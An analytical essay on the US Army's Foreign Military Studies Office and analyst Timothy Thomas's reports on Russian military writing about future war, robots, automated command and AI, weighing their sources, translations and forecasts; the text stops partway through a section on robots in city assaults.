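# The Foreign Military Studies Office and Timothy Thomas on Russian Military Thinking about AI and Future War

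## The office, its analyst and its Russian sources

The Foreign Military Studies Office (FMSO) is a US Army research office at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Its analysts read what other countries' soldiers, officials and newspapers publish about war and summarise it for American readers. Timothy Thomas, a specialist on the Soviet and then the Russian army, was an analyst there for 27 years. He reported what Russian officers wrote about future war, including its weapons, its opening days, robots, computerised command posts and eventually artificial intelligence. He continued this work at the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit company that does research for the US government. His reports are a long record in English of how the Russian military thought about such technology before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

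Thomas's work is a second-hand record of Russian military thinking. A Russian colonel's idea reaches an American captain through an editor in Moscow, a translator, and an analyst who chose that article over others from a year's issues. Anyone who wants to use Thomas's work needs to know roughly how this process works.

### The office

The Army set up the office in 1986 as the Soviet Army Studies Office. According to the Foreign Military Studies Office's *About FMSO*, its job was to learn about the Soviet Army, mainly from Soviet writings, and to share unclassified findings with readers ranging from students in military classrooms to senior commanders. Its staff included academics, analysts and foreign area officers, whom the Army trains in the language and affairs of one region. Much of the early work was history. The Vietnam Archive's *Soviet Army Studies Office Collection (1610) Finding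 Aid* (2005) lists work by David Glantz on Soviet operational art and by Jacob Kipp on Lenin and Clausewitz. When the Soviet Union fell, the office took its present name and expanded its scope to the rest of the world.

"Open source" here means material that anyone may lawfully obtain, such as journals, newspapers, books and published speeches. A notice in *Recasting the Red Star*, a 2011 Foreign Military Studies Office book by Thomas, adds contacts with foreign and American security specialists to these sources. It also lists the readers, first the Army, then the other services and the Defense Department, and finally the Treasury and Justice Departments.

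The office studies what foreign militaries "think they think", which is a narrower subject than what they can do. An article about combat robots in a Russian journal is good evidence that some Russian officer thought robots were worth arguing about, but rather poor evidence about the robots themselves. The office's sources do not include anything the Russian General Staff keeps secret.

For years FMSO belonged to the intelligence staff, or G-2, of Training and Doctrine Command, which ran the Army's schools and wrote its manuals. The Army closed that command on 26 September 2025, as Borgeson (2025) reported in *Turning the page*. AUSA's *Army Inactivates Training and Doctrine Command* explains that the Army merged it with Army Futures Command to form Transformation and Training Command, or T2COM, with headquarters in Austin, Texas. The new command began work on 2 October, according to Borgeson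 (2025) in *Transformation and Training Command activated*. The Foreign Military Studies Office's *OE Watch, Issue 9* (2025), dated 31 December, places the office in T2COM's G-2, still at Fort Leavenworth. FMSO may move again. In October 2026 the Army converted its Futures and Concepts Command into a Futures and Autonomy Command, under the Defense Department's new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Myers (2026) in *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command*.

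### The analyst

Thomas became a specialist on the Soviet army before the Soviet Union collapsed. According to *Mr. Timothy L. Thomas*, a March 2017 biography held by Congress, he earned an engineering degree at West Point, became a foreign area officer, and directed Soviet Studies at the US Army Russian Institute in Garmisch, Germany. He also inspected Soviet tactical operations under a European security agreement and served in the 82nd Airborne Division as a company commander and a brigade intelligence officer. bepress' *About Timothy Thomas* adds that he left the Army as a lieutenant colonel in 1993 and spent 27 years at FMSO. Since he was at MITRE by late 2018, he must have started at FMSO while still in the Army.

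He was also a member of two Russian bodies, the Academy of International Information and the Academy of Natural Sciences. The second is a voluntary association, separate from the state's Russian Academy of Sciences, so membership in it is better evidence that he knew Russian specialists than that he had official standing.

In March 2017 Thomas was still a senior analyst at FMSO. By November 2018, the date on the text of *Russian Forecasts of Future War* (Thomas 2019), he was writing for MITRE. US European Command, the headquarters for American forces in Europe, sponsored that report, and the Army's Futures and Concepts Center sponsored a later one, *Russian Military Art and Advanced Weaponry* (Thomas 2020). Both are a contractor's reports for a named customer, whereas his earlier monographs are FMSO's own. The two groups are easy to confuse because the *FMSO Books* page offers some of the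 MITRE-era reports for download beside the office's own, and the 2019 paper carries an Army University Press copyright line. FMSO and MITRE both print a notice that the views are not the government's.

### From a Moscow journal to an American desk

Most of the source material comes from five Russian periodicals. *Voennaya Mysl* (Military Thought) is the Defence Ministry's journal of military theory. The *Bulletin of the Academy of Military Science*, which some translators call the *Journal*, prints speeches by the chief of the General Staff, among other things. *Red Star* is the military's main newspaper, and *Army Journal* is one of its magazines. The *Military-Industrial Courier* is a private newspaper owned by Almaz-Antey, a partly state-controlled arms manufacturer.

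These differences affect how much weight a reader should give an article. FMSO's Russia analyst Bartles (2015), in *Getting Gerasimov Right*, compares the system to peer review, in which an officer opens a debate by publishing an article and others publish replies. On that account, most articles in *Voennaya Mysl* are contributions to a debate and shouldn't be read as policy. The *Courier* reaches a much larger audience, and senior commanders use it to advertise successes and float reforms.

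For *Recasting the Red Star*, Thomas relied until August 2009 on the Open Source Center, the US government's translation service for foreign media, and after that on translators working under government contract. Robert Love of FMSO translated some pieces himself and oversaw the commercial work. A decade later, the footnotes name Harold Orenstein as translator, and Thomas (2019), in *Russian Military Thought*, thanks him for translating "numerous key documents". Helion's *Harold Orenstein* describes him as a doctor of Slavic languages who had taught at the Garmisch institute and worked at FMSO as a translator, editor and analyst. Orenstein and Thomas therefore came from the same small professional circle, which helps keep the translations consistent but makes a shared misreading harder to catch.

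Another channel is East View, a company that sells Russian periodicals and publishes an English edition of *Voennaya Mysl*. *Thinking Like A Russian Officer* (Thomas, 2016), an FMSO monograph on how Russian officers assess future war, cites an article on deterrence that General Makhmut Gareev published in *Red Star* on 8 October 2008. The footnotes show that Thomas downloaded the article from East View in March 2010, and the monograph came out in May 2016. Some of that delay was by design, since the monograph surveys twelve years of writing, including articles only two months old. Still, the date of the Russian original is a better guide to the state of Russian AI than the date on the cover.

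Thomas claimed sole responsibility only for "the selection and analysis of the material others translated". The selection is the hardest part for an outsider to check. A reader who knows some Russian can compare a summary with its original, but can't easily find out which articles Thomas left out.

FMSO's periodical *OE Watch* (short for "operational environment") is more transparent because each item pairs an analyst's commentary with a translated excerpt from the foreign source, so readers can compare the two. In the last issue of 2025, Bartles introduces a September 2025 article from the Russian daily *Izvestiya* by Dmitry Kuzyakin, a drone designer who runs a company supplying drones for the war in Ukraine. In Bartles's summary, Western observers worry that AI will replace drone operators, while Kuzyakin holds that people remain the most valuable part of any unmanned system because soldiers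 must repair and modify equipment in the field and change tactics as the enemy adapts, and AI cannot do all of this alone.

In the excerpt underneath, Kuzyakin mainly argues that shooting down a drone achieves little, since another arrives in minutes, and that lasting protection requires finding and disabling the crew. He dismisses AI in one sentence of the translated passage: "There is no place for artificial intelligence 'terminators' or fictional 'combat robots'". He may say more in the parts that FMSO cut. But judging by what was printed, much of the argument about AI comes from the American commentary, which places a Russian article about killing drone crews in a Western debate about automation. Kuzyakin also has a commercial interest, since he makes and sells the kind of machine whose operators he praises. The item is decent evidence that a well-placed Russian could dismiss AI in a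 national newspaper in 2025, but it does not establish how much autonomy Russian drones had.

### What one word can carry

Bartles's best-known article is about an earlier misreading. In February 2013 General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, published "The Value of Science Is in the Foresight" in the *Military-Industrial Courier*. After Russia seized Crimea a year later, Western commentators went back to the piece and read it as a "Gerasimov Doctrine", a plan for "hybrid" war that blended troops with propaganda, subversion and economic pressure.

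Bartles starts with the title, in which "foresight" is a technical term, though English readers may take it as a pleasant abstraction. The Soviet *Military Encyclopedic Dictionary* of 1983 defines it as "the process of cognition regarding possible changes in military affairs", based on knowledge of the laws of war. On this view, Russian military science is the science of future war, and practising it is part of the General Staff's job. Read this way, the title indicates that the officer responsible for foresight is reporting what he foresees.

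Gerasimov's article describes a pattern he attributes to the United States, in which political opposition, sanctions and covert force bring a government down before any open invasion. He puts the ratio of nonmilitary to military measures at about four to one. He also writes that every war has its own logic, a claim that would be out of place in a doctrine. Bartles suspects that Gerasimov was writing for Russia's political leaders, whom the Defence Ministry wanted to impress as it competed with the security services for money.

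Gerasimov's title alone proves little, because the dictionary was thirty years old when he wrote and "foresight" is an ordinary Russian word as well as a technical one. But the term had a long history in Soviet military thought, and Bartles cites a 1988 study of it by Kipp, written when FMSO still studied the Soviet military. Others reached the same conclusion about the "Gerasimov doctrine". Stefanovich (2019) wrote in *The Moscow Times* that it never existed, and Fridman recalls that Mark Galeotti, who coined the phrase, publicly apologised for it.

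A harder objection is that Soviet authors often described their own ideas as a foreign army's, and Thomas raised the possibility in 2016 that Russian generals were doing it again. If so, an account of American methods could also be a statement of Russian ones. Bartles shows that the article belongs to a genre of forecasts, but he cannot show that its author did not intend to act on the forecast. He also reports that Russia was experimenting with unconventional counters of its own. The warning still holds against mirror-imaging, the error of reading one's own concepts into another country's thinking. "Hybrid war" was a Western label, and it led people to look for a Russian plan by that name.

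### The vocabulary of future war

Gerasimov's article includes a table that compares traditional "forms and methods" of war (roughly, how forces are organised and how they fight) with new ones. Western readers mostly overlooked it. The new column includes robots and several terms that recur throughout Thomas's work.

The initial period of war is the opening phase, in which forces deployed beforehand pursue early goals or prepare the way for the main force. Operations begin after strategic deployment in the traditional column and in peacetime in the new one. In his 2019 report, Thomas warns that, with cyber weapons, the initial period may end a conflict before it has properly started. The war in Ukraine does not fit that forecast well, since it was still going on nearly four years after the invasion of February 2022.

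In noncontact war, long-range precision weapons do the damage and large ground forces seldom meet. The concept builds on older Soviet theory, which McDermott (2021), in *Russian Military Thought on the Changing Character of War*, connects with the "revolution in military affairs", the idea that new technology was transforming combat. Drones fit the concept imperfectly, since Kuzyakin's crews sit well behind the front but are still hunted there by other crews.

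"Weapons based on new physical principles" is a Russian category that covers lasers, directed-energy and electromagnetic weapons, and more speculative devices. The category is loosely defined. Thomas's 2016 summary includes hypersonic missiles, although they hardly involve new physics. Gerasimov's table lists robotic systems separately from this category, so a Russian promise of weapons based on new physical principles is not by itself a promise of AI.

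A reconnaissance-strike system links sensors, a command post and long-range weapons so troops can hit a target soon after finding it. *Recasting the Red Star* traces the idea from the Soviet reconnaissance-strike "complex" to an "information-strike" system, meant for a strategic blow against an opponent's information networks. Some Russian experts hoped such links would let a force destroy a target in one engagement, without long suppressive bombardment.

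The command post in the middle is the slow part, and automated control systems are meant to speed it up. These are computer systems that help commanders direct troops and weapons, though the same Russian term also covers systems that run infrastructure. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Revolution in Russian Military Decision-Making*, Moscow bought modern ones as part of an effort to make decisions faster and more efficient, from the strategic level down to the tactical. A system that plots positions and passes orders can count as automated without any machine learning, so the phrase "automated control system" in an older Russian article does not by itself indicate AI.

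The two subjects have since become more closely linked. In April 2025 President Vladimir Putin called for the use of Russian-made AI in "comprehensive automated military management systems". T2COM (2025), a paper from FMSO's parent command that does not carry the office's name, quotes him but concludes that Russia's AI sector is lagging.

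## "Thinking Like a Russian Officer" (2016)

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Western analysts spent two years trying to name what it had done. Thomas thought they were mostly applying Western ideas to the Russian army. His 2016 monograph starts instead from the concepts Russian officers use themselves. It discusses AI only briefly, along with robots and automated command, as part of a larger argument about future war. A reader has to follow that argument to judge the value of the few passages on AI.

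The monograph draws on 45 articles, most of them from 2003 to 2016. That is only three or four a year from a monthly journal and several other periodicals, so how often a topic appears in the monograph is weak evidence of how often Russian officers wrote about it. Thomas sorts the writers into four groups by office and standing, a sensible precaution because most articles in *Voennaya Mysl* are contributions to a debate. Gerasimov headed the General Staff when he wrote, while S. G. Chekinov and S. A. Bogdanov, whose joint articles did much to shape Western ideas of how Russia would fight, were a colonel in the reserves and a retired lieutenant general. The grouping helps readers judge who could have acted on an idea, but isn't much help in assessing whether it would work.

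### Forecasting

The assessment that Thomas attributes to Russian officers begins with forecasting, the organised study of how future war, weapons, economies and enemy plans may develop. *Forecasting in Military Affairs*, a 1975 Soviet book by Yu. V. Chuyev and Yu. B. Mikhaylov, listed nine kinds, including political, economic, scientific and military-technical forecasting, with a separate category for the enemy's situation. Thomas's monograph lists four types and three time ranges, and he later wrote a separate report on the subject. Forecasters in this tradition have to consider what the country's factories will be able to build as well as what its army wants.

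Thomas also reports a Russian claim from 2014 that the precision of forecasts falls with the square of time. A 15-year forecast would be nine times less precise than a 5-year one, and a 30-year forecast would be 36 times less precise.

Suppose that officers can date the arrival of a new weapon to within one year when it is five years away. Under this rule, their margin of error for a weapon thirty years away would be 36 years, which is longer than the forecast period. The error would equal the length of the forecast at 25 years, and beyond that there would be little point in giving a date.

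The rule looks more exact than it can be, because "precision" has no unit here and it is hard to imagine what data would support squaring the time instead of cubing it. Some things are also much easier to forecast than others. An officer in 1990 could have been confident that Russia would still have a long land border in 2020, but would have had little idea what a computer could do by then. Still, the rule is decent advice if nobody takes the number literally, and it should make forecasters most cautious about subjects like AI.

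### Correlation of forces and means

The next step is to compare the two sides by assessing the correlation of forces and means. *Russian Assessments and Applications of the Correlation of Forces and Means* (Reach, Kilambi and Cozad, 2020), a RAND study, defines this as how the military strength of two opponents compares worldwide, within a region or in one locality. The Soviet military dictionary of 1983 treated it as an objective measure of combat power that a commander could use to determine how far one side was superior. Staffs count units and weapons on both sides and adjust the totals for quality.

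Boyer and Battersby (2025) give a more detailed account in *Differences in Russian Military Planning Underscore Importance of "Thinking Red"*, an article for the US Army intelligence staff to which FMSO belongs. They still cite Thomas's monograph for the Russian belief that military history follows laws. They say planners plot a curve of how the two forces shrink as they fight, which ends when one side is annihilated and the other has lost a certain percentage of its force. Since few armies fight to the last man, the planners also estimate when the enemy will give up, then adjust the variables until their own side has enough forces left at that point. Higher headquarters supply values for things that are hard to count, such as training and fighting spirit.

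The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published the simplest curve of this kind during the First World War. He assumed that each side loses soldiers in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it. It follows that if each side's number of soldiers is squared and multiplied by a figure for their quality, the difference between the two results stays constant throughout the fight. If 3,000 soldiers fight 1,000 equally good ones to the end, the larger side has √(3,000² − 1,000²), or about 2,828, left, a loss of 6 percent. If each of the 1,000 is four times as effective, the larger side still wins but loses 25 percent. The smaller side needs soldiers nine times as effective to draw.

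Russian staffs use more elaborate models, but the example shows how AI would affect the calculation. An autonomous robot would be represented by a figure for its quality. The result depends heavily on that figure, but in 2016 nobody had much battle data for estimating it.

Boyer and Battersby call the approach fundamentally deterministic because it treats the outcome as fixed regardless of what people decide. They also list traditional Russian planning ratios, such as three to one for attacking a fortified position and one to three for defending a prepared one. US Army staff manuals have long given the same ratios as American rules of thumb. The two armies may have arrived at the same numbers, but the overlap is awkward in an article that warns against mirror-imaging.

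According to Boyer and Battersby, a Russian motorised rifle regiment has five people in its operations section, while an American Stryker brigade has 56. The brigade's larger size explains only part of the gap. An army that plans by formula with so few planners has an obvious reason to want computers at its command posts, and it had that reason well before machine learning was an option.

### Forms and methods

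Once officers have a forecast and a comparison of forces, they have to decide how to fight. Russian authors discuss this as "forms and methods". Forms are the organisation and scale of military action, such as an operation or a smaller engagement. Methods are the weapons and techniques used to carry it out. Gerasimov used the phrase "forms and methods" eleven times in his 2013 article and mentioned neither hybrid nor new-generation war.

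The distinction is useful for thinking about robots. In a 2010 article in *Voennaya Mysl*, M. G. Valeyev and N. L. Romas argued that a method depends less on the characteristics of weapons than on "the art of their employment". On that view, a robot that takes over a soldier's patrol is new equipment for an old method. The method changes when commanders use robots in ways they could never have used soldiers, such as sending two hundred at one air-defence site until it runs out of missiles. If the army then sets up separate units for this purpose, the form changes too. By the standards of Russian military science, then, merely listing robots among future weapons does not explain how they would change war.

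### Crimea

Thomas applies these steps to the seizure of Crimea, and the events fit them. A forecast would have had to cover the likely reactions of NATO, the new government in Kyiv and the Ukrainian garrisons. The correlation of forces favoured Russia, which already had troops at its naval base in Sevastopol and faced a country whose president had just fled. The form was a limited operation by special forces and naval infantry alongside local armed groups. The methods included soldiers without insignia, blockades of Ukrainian bases, and a referendum held under occupation.

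But Thomas infers this reasoning from what Russia did and what its officers had published. He doesn't document that the General Staff went through these steps in 2014. The inference is also very hard to disprove, because he concludes from Russia's action that the correlation looked favourable, and could just as easily have concluded from inaction that it looked unfavourable. Thomas argued the same way about the Arctic, where he took Russia's military build-up as a sign that its assessment was favourable.

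Analysts who know the steps also can't be sure what numbers an officer will put into them. If the General Staff made the same kind of assessment before February 2022, it badly underestimated how hard Ukraine would fight. An American analyst who followed every step correctly with realistic figures might well have concluded that Russia wouldn't invade.

### The passages on AI and robots

The words "artificial intelligence" appear to occur only once in the monograph, in material from a 2009 article by Bogdanov and V. N. Gorbunov on the character of armed conflict in the twenty-first century. They correctly predicted greater use of AI, but the prediction was so general that it would have been correct for almost any large army.

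Robots get more attention. In 2011, Novozhilova treated autonomous robots as a cause for worry. In 2012, Starodubtsev and his co-authors discussed seizing an enemy's automated control systems. This is a broad ambition, since these include systems that run infrastructure, and an attacker could pursue it without AI. Their discussion may be the most farsighted of these passages, because each system an army automates is another that an intruder could take over.

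Chekinov and Bogdanov were more specific in 2013. They wrote that the attacker in a new-generation war would probably open with an aerospace operation lasting several days, and that the defender should expect robots to take part in it. They meant mainly drones, but also robotic systems able to fight independently. They thought it "very probable" that the attacker would achieve his goals before deploying any ground troops (quoted in Thomas, 2020, *The Chekinov-Bogdanov Commentaries of 2010-2017*). Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine went differently, with armoured columns crossing the border on the first day, but Chekinov and Bogdanov's emphasis on drones has held up much better.

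The same 2013 article describes attackers manipulating "intelligent machines" from a distance. A search for "artificial intelligence" would miss that phrase, so the single mention of the term understates the monograph's coverage of the subject. In 2014 Gerasimov and the analyst Konstantin Sivkov both wrote about robotic systems. Gerasimov's interest matters more because he could order the General Staff to act on it.

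In the most detailed of these passages, though, the robots belong to the enemy. Chekinov and Bogdanov wrote about what a defender should expect, and they took many of their lessons from the American campaign against Iraq in 1991. In his 2020 commentary for MITRE, Thomas points out that the United States had already fielded many of the systems they described, while Russia was still developing them. He reads the article as evidence of both Russian paranoia and a Russian plan to respond. The first reading is better supported, because an officer who warns of an attack by robots is clearly worried about them, but it takes other evidence, such as budgets or trials, to show that his own army is building them.

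### New-generation war and new-type war

Thomas traces the phrase "new-generation war" to a 2008 article on robotics. By the time Chekinov and Bogdanov made it famous in 2013, it also covered propaganda, disinformation, electronic warfare and air strikes on factories and government buildings. Western analysts devoted whole studies to the concept.

Russian officers meanwhile switched to the label "new-type" war. In early 2015 General Andrei Kartapolov, then head of the General Staff's Main Operations Directorate, published an article and a diagram explaining it. By October 2016 Thomas (2016), in *The Evolution of Russian Military Thought*, judged that "new-type" appeared to have become the preferred term, since the General Staff backed it. Chekinov and Bogdanov's last joint article, published in January 2017, supports his judgment, as it uses "new-type" twelve times and "new-generation" not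 at all. Thomas suggests that they may simply have been following Gerasimov. They have published nothing since, and he found no explanation for this.

In the same commentary he says that new-generation war was about weapons, while new-type war was about military, nonmilitary and other kinds of fighting. This distinction is too simple, because his own summary of the 2013 article lists information and psychological warfare first among the features of new-generation war. The emphasis probably did change, but not towards robots, which his summary of the 2017 article doesn't mention. Anyone who had followed only the label that prevailed would have thought that Russian officers had lost interest in machines.

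It is also unclear whether new-type war describes Western or Russian methods. Kartapolov presented it as an American practice, with Iraq and Libya as examples, and Chekinov and Bogdanov wrote in 2017 that the West had been waging it since the Second World War. To Western readers, Kartapolov's description looked very much like what Russia had just done in Ukraine. Thomas leaves open whether Kartapolov was following the old Soviet habit of presenting one's own plans as foreign ones. A sentence about robots in such an article could therefore be a warning about American weapons or a request for Russian ones.

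According to Sokov (2025), in *Russian Hybrid (New Generation) Warfare in the Time of a Systemic Political-Military Transition*, the Russian military informally adopted parts of the American idea of hybrid warfare without accepting the term. Its own term, "new generation warfare", referred more narrowly to the military operations within a wider conflict. If Sokov is right, a third possibility is that Russian officers sincerely believed they were describing the United States and copied what they described.

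### Robots and earthquake weapons

Thomas's method protects against mirror-imaging because it starts from Russian terms. His longer MITRE study of Russian military thought (Thomas, 2019) has the same aim. But Sokov's account suggests that an army can adopt an idea while rejecting its name, in which case an analyst who follows the terms will sometimes miss the idea.

The method helps much less when a Russian author writes something implausible. In their 2013 article, Chekinov and Bogdanov expected future wars to involve artificially caused earthquakes, typhoons and heavy rain lasting long enough to damage a country's economy. They repeated this in 2015 in almost the same words. In 2011 they had discussed HAARP, an American research station in Alaska that studies the upper atmosphere with radio waves. They said it could find bunkers and knock out ballistic missiles, and passed on the belief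 that it could cause earthquakes and tsunamis. HAARP's transmitters briefly heat small patches of very thin air far above the ground, whereas earthquakes start kilometres down in solid rock.

The monograph puts AI alongside weapons like these and gives the reader little help in deciding which to take seriously. This is partly defensible, because FMSO's job is to report what foreign officers think, and if a Russian general believes in earthquake weapons, that is worth knowing, since he may spend money on them. But a reader in 2016 who wanted to know what Russia might do with AI needed some help judging the claims. It would have been enough to ask whether a physical mechanism existed and whether anyone had shown it working. Drones easily passed both tests, while earthquake weapons failed both. Machines that fight independently passed in part, because some warships already carried guns that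 could track and shoot down incoming missiles without a human decision for each shot.

By 2020 Thomas had some doubts, and called the focus of the 2011 article "very odd". Yet ten pages later, in the conclusion to the same commentary, he lists attempts to induce climate change among the possible opening moves of a future war, without any such remark. Someone who read only the conclusion would take it for a serious possibility. A more sceptical reader might have dismissed the whole list as fantasy, including the robots.

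## "Kremlin Kontrol" and the other works of 2015 to 2020

Thomas (2015), in *Russia military strategy*, devotes some twenty pages to Russian military robots, with their names, weapons and dates. He finished this book a few months before the 2016 monograph, and it is longer and covers robots in more detail. He returned to the subject in a 2021 report, by which time he was also writing about AI separately. Between 2015 and 2021 he wrote *Kremlin Kontrol*, a book about control, and a paper on forecasting. FMSO published the two books, and MITRE published the paper and the 2021 report.

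### Robots and their operators

The Foreign Military Studies Office book covers drones in a chapter on new equipment and other robots in a chapter on future war. Thomas starts his account of the robots in 2012, when the Defence Ministry set up a System for Advanced Military Research and Development with a Main Research and Test Center for Robotics. In August 2013, Deputy Defence Minister Oleg Ostapenko promised to saturate the troops with robots by 2020–2025. In November 2014, Oleg Martyanov, who ran an official working group on combat robots, said every military district would get a company of them, and so would the fleets.

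Most of the machines were remote-controlled vehicles. The Uran-6 clears mines with its operator up to a kilometre away, and army engineers used it in Chechnya in 2014. The Uran-9 carries anti-tank missiles and either a 30 mm cannon or a machine gun. The Platforma-M, a small tracked vehicle with a machine gun and grenade launchers, took part in an exercise in June 2014, although deliveries were not due to start until 2018. Thomas found most of this in news agency reports, television programmes and the ministry's website, so it mainly shows what Russia was announcing.

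A few projects went further. One robot for guarding missile bases could reportedly track and destroy targets automatically. The developers of Udar, an unmanned version of the BMP-3 infantry fighting vehicle, were working on algorithms to recognise and avoid obstacles. In October 2015 the broadcaster RT reported on Unicum, an AI software package, under a headline that compared it with Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. Unicum could supposedly run up to ten robots, assign their roles, choose a "commander" and request replacements for disabled machines. Thomas separately lists a report of the same date that the United Instrument Manufacturing Corporation had technology for running up to ten robots at once. The two are almost certainly the same product, so a count of his entries would be too high.

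The book's best argument for autonomy comes from a February 2015 television programme. A speaker said that jamming the transmitters would stop remote-controlled machines, but "If our hardware has a brain inside, then it cannot be jammed." That is about half right, because a robot that makes its own decisions can carry on without a radio link to its operator, but a jammer can still interfere with its satellite navigation or radar. If the link is jammed, the operator also cannot call the robot off.

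Thomas doesn't scrutinise some of the numbers closely enough. In September 2015 the *Military-Industrial Courier* printed Leonid Orlenko's plan for attacking a built-up area. Six remote-controlled robots go in first, followed by three tanks and ten infantry fighting vehicles with crews. According to Russian calculations, this company has seven times the firepower of a normal one, which has the same 13 crewed vehicles but no robots. If each crewed vehicle counts as one unit of firepower, the normal company has 13 units and the robotised one has 91. The six robots would have to supply the other 78, so each would need 13 units, as much firepower as an entire normal company. Perhaps the calculation included better reconnaissance or lower losses, but Thomas doesn't explain it. A staff officer who used that figure to calculate the correlation of forces would badly overrate his own side.

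The forecast that robots would reach 30 percent by 2025 has a similar problem, because Thomas's sources disagree about what the percentage measures. In one version, 30 percent of the forces' military technology would include robotic hardware, while in another, robots would make up 30 percent of the force structure. A 2014 report said that the force needed to grow by 20 to 30 percent through robotised weapons. A tank with a remote-control kit would count towards the first target, but meeting the second would mean rebuilding much of the army.

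Thomas also reports the difficulties. One Russian article blamed bureaucracy and corruption, and mentioned a mine-clearing robot copied from an American model. Others pointed to the industry's dependence on imported components. *The Moscow Times* was unimpressed by a humanoid battle robot that Putin saw in January 2015. The robot had no visible weapon and could move only very slowly.

### Russia's versions of DARPA

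Thomas describes the Advanced Research Foundation, which Russia founded in 2012, as the equivalent of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The foundation had up to 45 projects, including a robot to guard missile silos, an android and "telepathic contact between man and machine", which meant steering drones with electrical signals from the operator's brain. Vitaliy Davydov, a senior manager at the foundation, hoped that one person could eventually command a platoon of robots by thought. That would need a great deal of computing, but it was meant to extend the operator's control, whereas Unicum was supposed to take over part of the operator's job.

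According to Davydov, the foundation starts from critical threats to the country, looks for ways to counter them, and has each proposal reviewed on technical and economic grounds before a council decides. Thomas doesn't give the foundation's budget, so the comparison with DARPA is hard to judge.

Thomas suggested that the foundation's military counterpart is the Defence Ministry's Advanced Inter-Branch Research and Special Projects Directorate, which dates from 2005. Its head, Colonel Sergey Pankov, listed robots with AI and "bio-hybrid" devices among the innovations it was pursuing. The ministry also formed "science companies", in which about 60 soldiers aged 18 to 27 spend their year of service in laboratories and computer centres. Thomas counted about twelve such companies by the end of 2015, though he warned that the public information was patchy.

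In the book's survey of military theory, AI is still just one item in lists. Gerasimov mentioned AI research in 2013, and Chekinov and Bogdanov included AI in 2015 among the things that would alter combat. Russia's military doctrine of December 2014 matters more than any article because it is official policy. The features of modern conflict that Thomas quotes from it include drones, robotised weapons and automated command, but not AI.

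### Control

In *Kremlin kontrol*, Thomas (2017) examined what the subtitle calls "Russia's political-military reality". An untitled entry in the Foreign Military Studies Office's *FMSO Bookshelf* closely matches the book. It describes a study of how authoritarian governments, lacking legitimacy and afraid of street protests, rely on patriotism and control to stay in power. The first part of the study examines the system of control that Putin inherited or built. The second covers military command and control, and the methodical way Russian military analysts try to set limits on their environment.

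The entry does not mention robots or AI, but its argument applies to both. Leaders preoccupied with control have good reason to want automated command posts, which let headquarters see and direct more of what their troops are doing, but less reason to want weapons that choose their own targets. The entry quotes a remark about Putin's outlook from a book by the writer Arkady Ostrovsky: "Anything you don't control by definition represents a threat". An official who took that literally would prefer a remotely operated Uran-9 to a robot with "a brain inside", unless an enemy was jamming the Uran-9's link to its operator.

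### Forecasting without AI

In January 2019 MITRE published Thomas's *Russian Forecasts of Future War*. Thomas argues that Russian forecasting appears to depend on two inputs. One is Putin's direction to the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, which is based on national interests, new discoveries and advice from specialists. The other is the planners' own study of scientific and military trends. Planners combine the two into predictions and adjust them for the current situation.

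Thomas concedes that outsiders can only guess at Putin's input, and he spends the paper on the other input. He leaves out a public remark Putin had made to schoolchildren in September 2017, that whoever led in AI would rule the world. It was a fairly clear sign of what the president thought important, though it wasn't an order to the General Staff. Thomas quoted the remark in 2021, but it would have been most useful in this paper.

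For the military's side of the process, Thomas relies partly on V. V. Kruglov, a major general in the reserve. In a 2016 article in *Voennaya Mysl*, Kruglov wrote that forecasting should predict global changes 20 to 30 years ahead and threats to the country 30 to 50 years ahead. He also recommended new forecasts every three to six months, because weapons, methods and local conditions change so often. At that rate, a prediction about a war 30 years away would be revised 60 to 120 times. Frequent revision suits a subject like AI, where a forecast can go out of date within months. It is most useful for things an army can change quickly, such as software and training, and less useful for shipbuilding, where plans can't change every quarter.

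In 2017 Kruglov wrote about forecasting again in the same journal, this time with Lieutenant Colonel V. I. Yakupov. They wrote that armed struggle was becoming more complex and had spread into new information-communication, psychological and cognitive spheres. They expected new types of weapons to appear soon and open up further spheres that were hardly visible yet. They thought forecasting was difficult partly because knowledge advances unevenly, so it is hard to predict which country will make a discovery or how the discovery will help that country's army.

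This would have been a natural place to discuss AI. Thomas points out that Kruglov and Yakupov mentioned neither AI nor quantum computing. He thought such discoveries "may double forecasting difficulties", though he offers no calculation for "double". He uses the words "artificial intelligence" nowhere else in the paper, a survey of Russian ideas about future war from 2012 to 2018.

This omission is only limited evidence of how the Russian military viewed AI. Kruglov and Yakupov were writing about method, and their unnamed future weapons could include AI. Their article also appeared a few months before Putin's remark. Nor was the idea new to Russian officers, since in 2009 Bogdanov and Gorbunov had predicted greater use of AI. But the Defence Ministry's own journal published an article by two specialists on how to forecast war that did not deal with AI, which would be surprising if the journal's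 editors and readers had considered AI central.

The paper's other forecasters were more interested in different weapons. In 2012 G. A. Naletov listed climate, ozone and genetic weapons among the additions Russia should consider. In 2017 V. A. Kiselev described "behavioral wars", which would manipulate people's habits, as the weapons of tomorrow. Robots appear in several of these lists, usually with no explanation of how they would fight.

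Gerasimov gave them a little more prominence in 2018, when he described a probable future war to the Academy of Military Science. He expected extensive use of precision weapons and other new types, including robot technology. The enemy's economy and system of government would be priority targets, there would be heavy activity in space and the information sphere, and countering communications, reconnaissance and navigation systems would play a special role. He also foresaw drones that could both find and strike targets. In the passages Thomas reports, Gerasimov didn't connect the use of robots with the attacks on communications and navigation. But if both sides make such attacks, remote-controlled robots will be among the first things to fail, which makes autonomy more attractive.

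In August 2019 Thomas reused the paper as a chapter of *Russian Military Thought*. He wrote in the introduction that AI and quantum computing promised opportunities for military art, which he defined as the innovative use of knowledge. None of the book's twelve chapters is about AI or quantum computing.

### City assaults and neural networks

*Russia's Conduct of War* (Thomas, 2021), which MITRE published in January 2021, was the first of these works to have a heading for AI. Many of its section headings still carry the year 2020. One short section covers robotics, and the next covers AI and quantum computing. *Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021), a report entirely about robots, followed in February.

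The robotics part of the January report is more useful than the long catalogue of 2015 because it explains how an officer planned to use the robots. In a 2017 article, P. A. Dul'nev proposed sending robots ahead in attacks on cities, where assault groups suffer the heaviest losses. Light robots and drones would find and destroy mortars and machine guns. Heavy robots with tank-like armour would then advance under artillery fire and fire directly at the defenders, while others cleared a way through obstacles. Medium and light robots would cover them, protect remote-controlled vehicles carrying explosives to the target, and sweep the objective afterwards. In Russian terms, this is a change of method, and the new subgroups of robots come close to a change of form.

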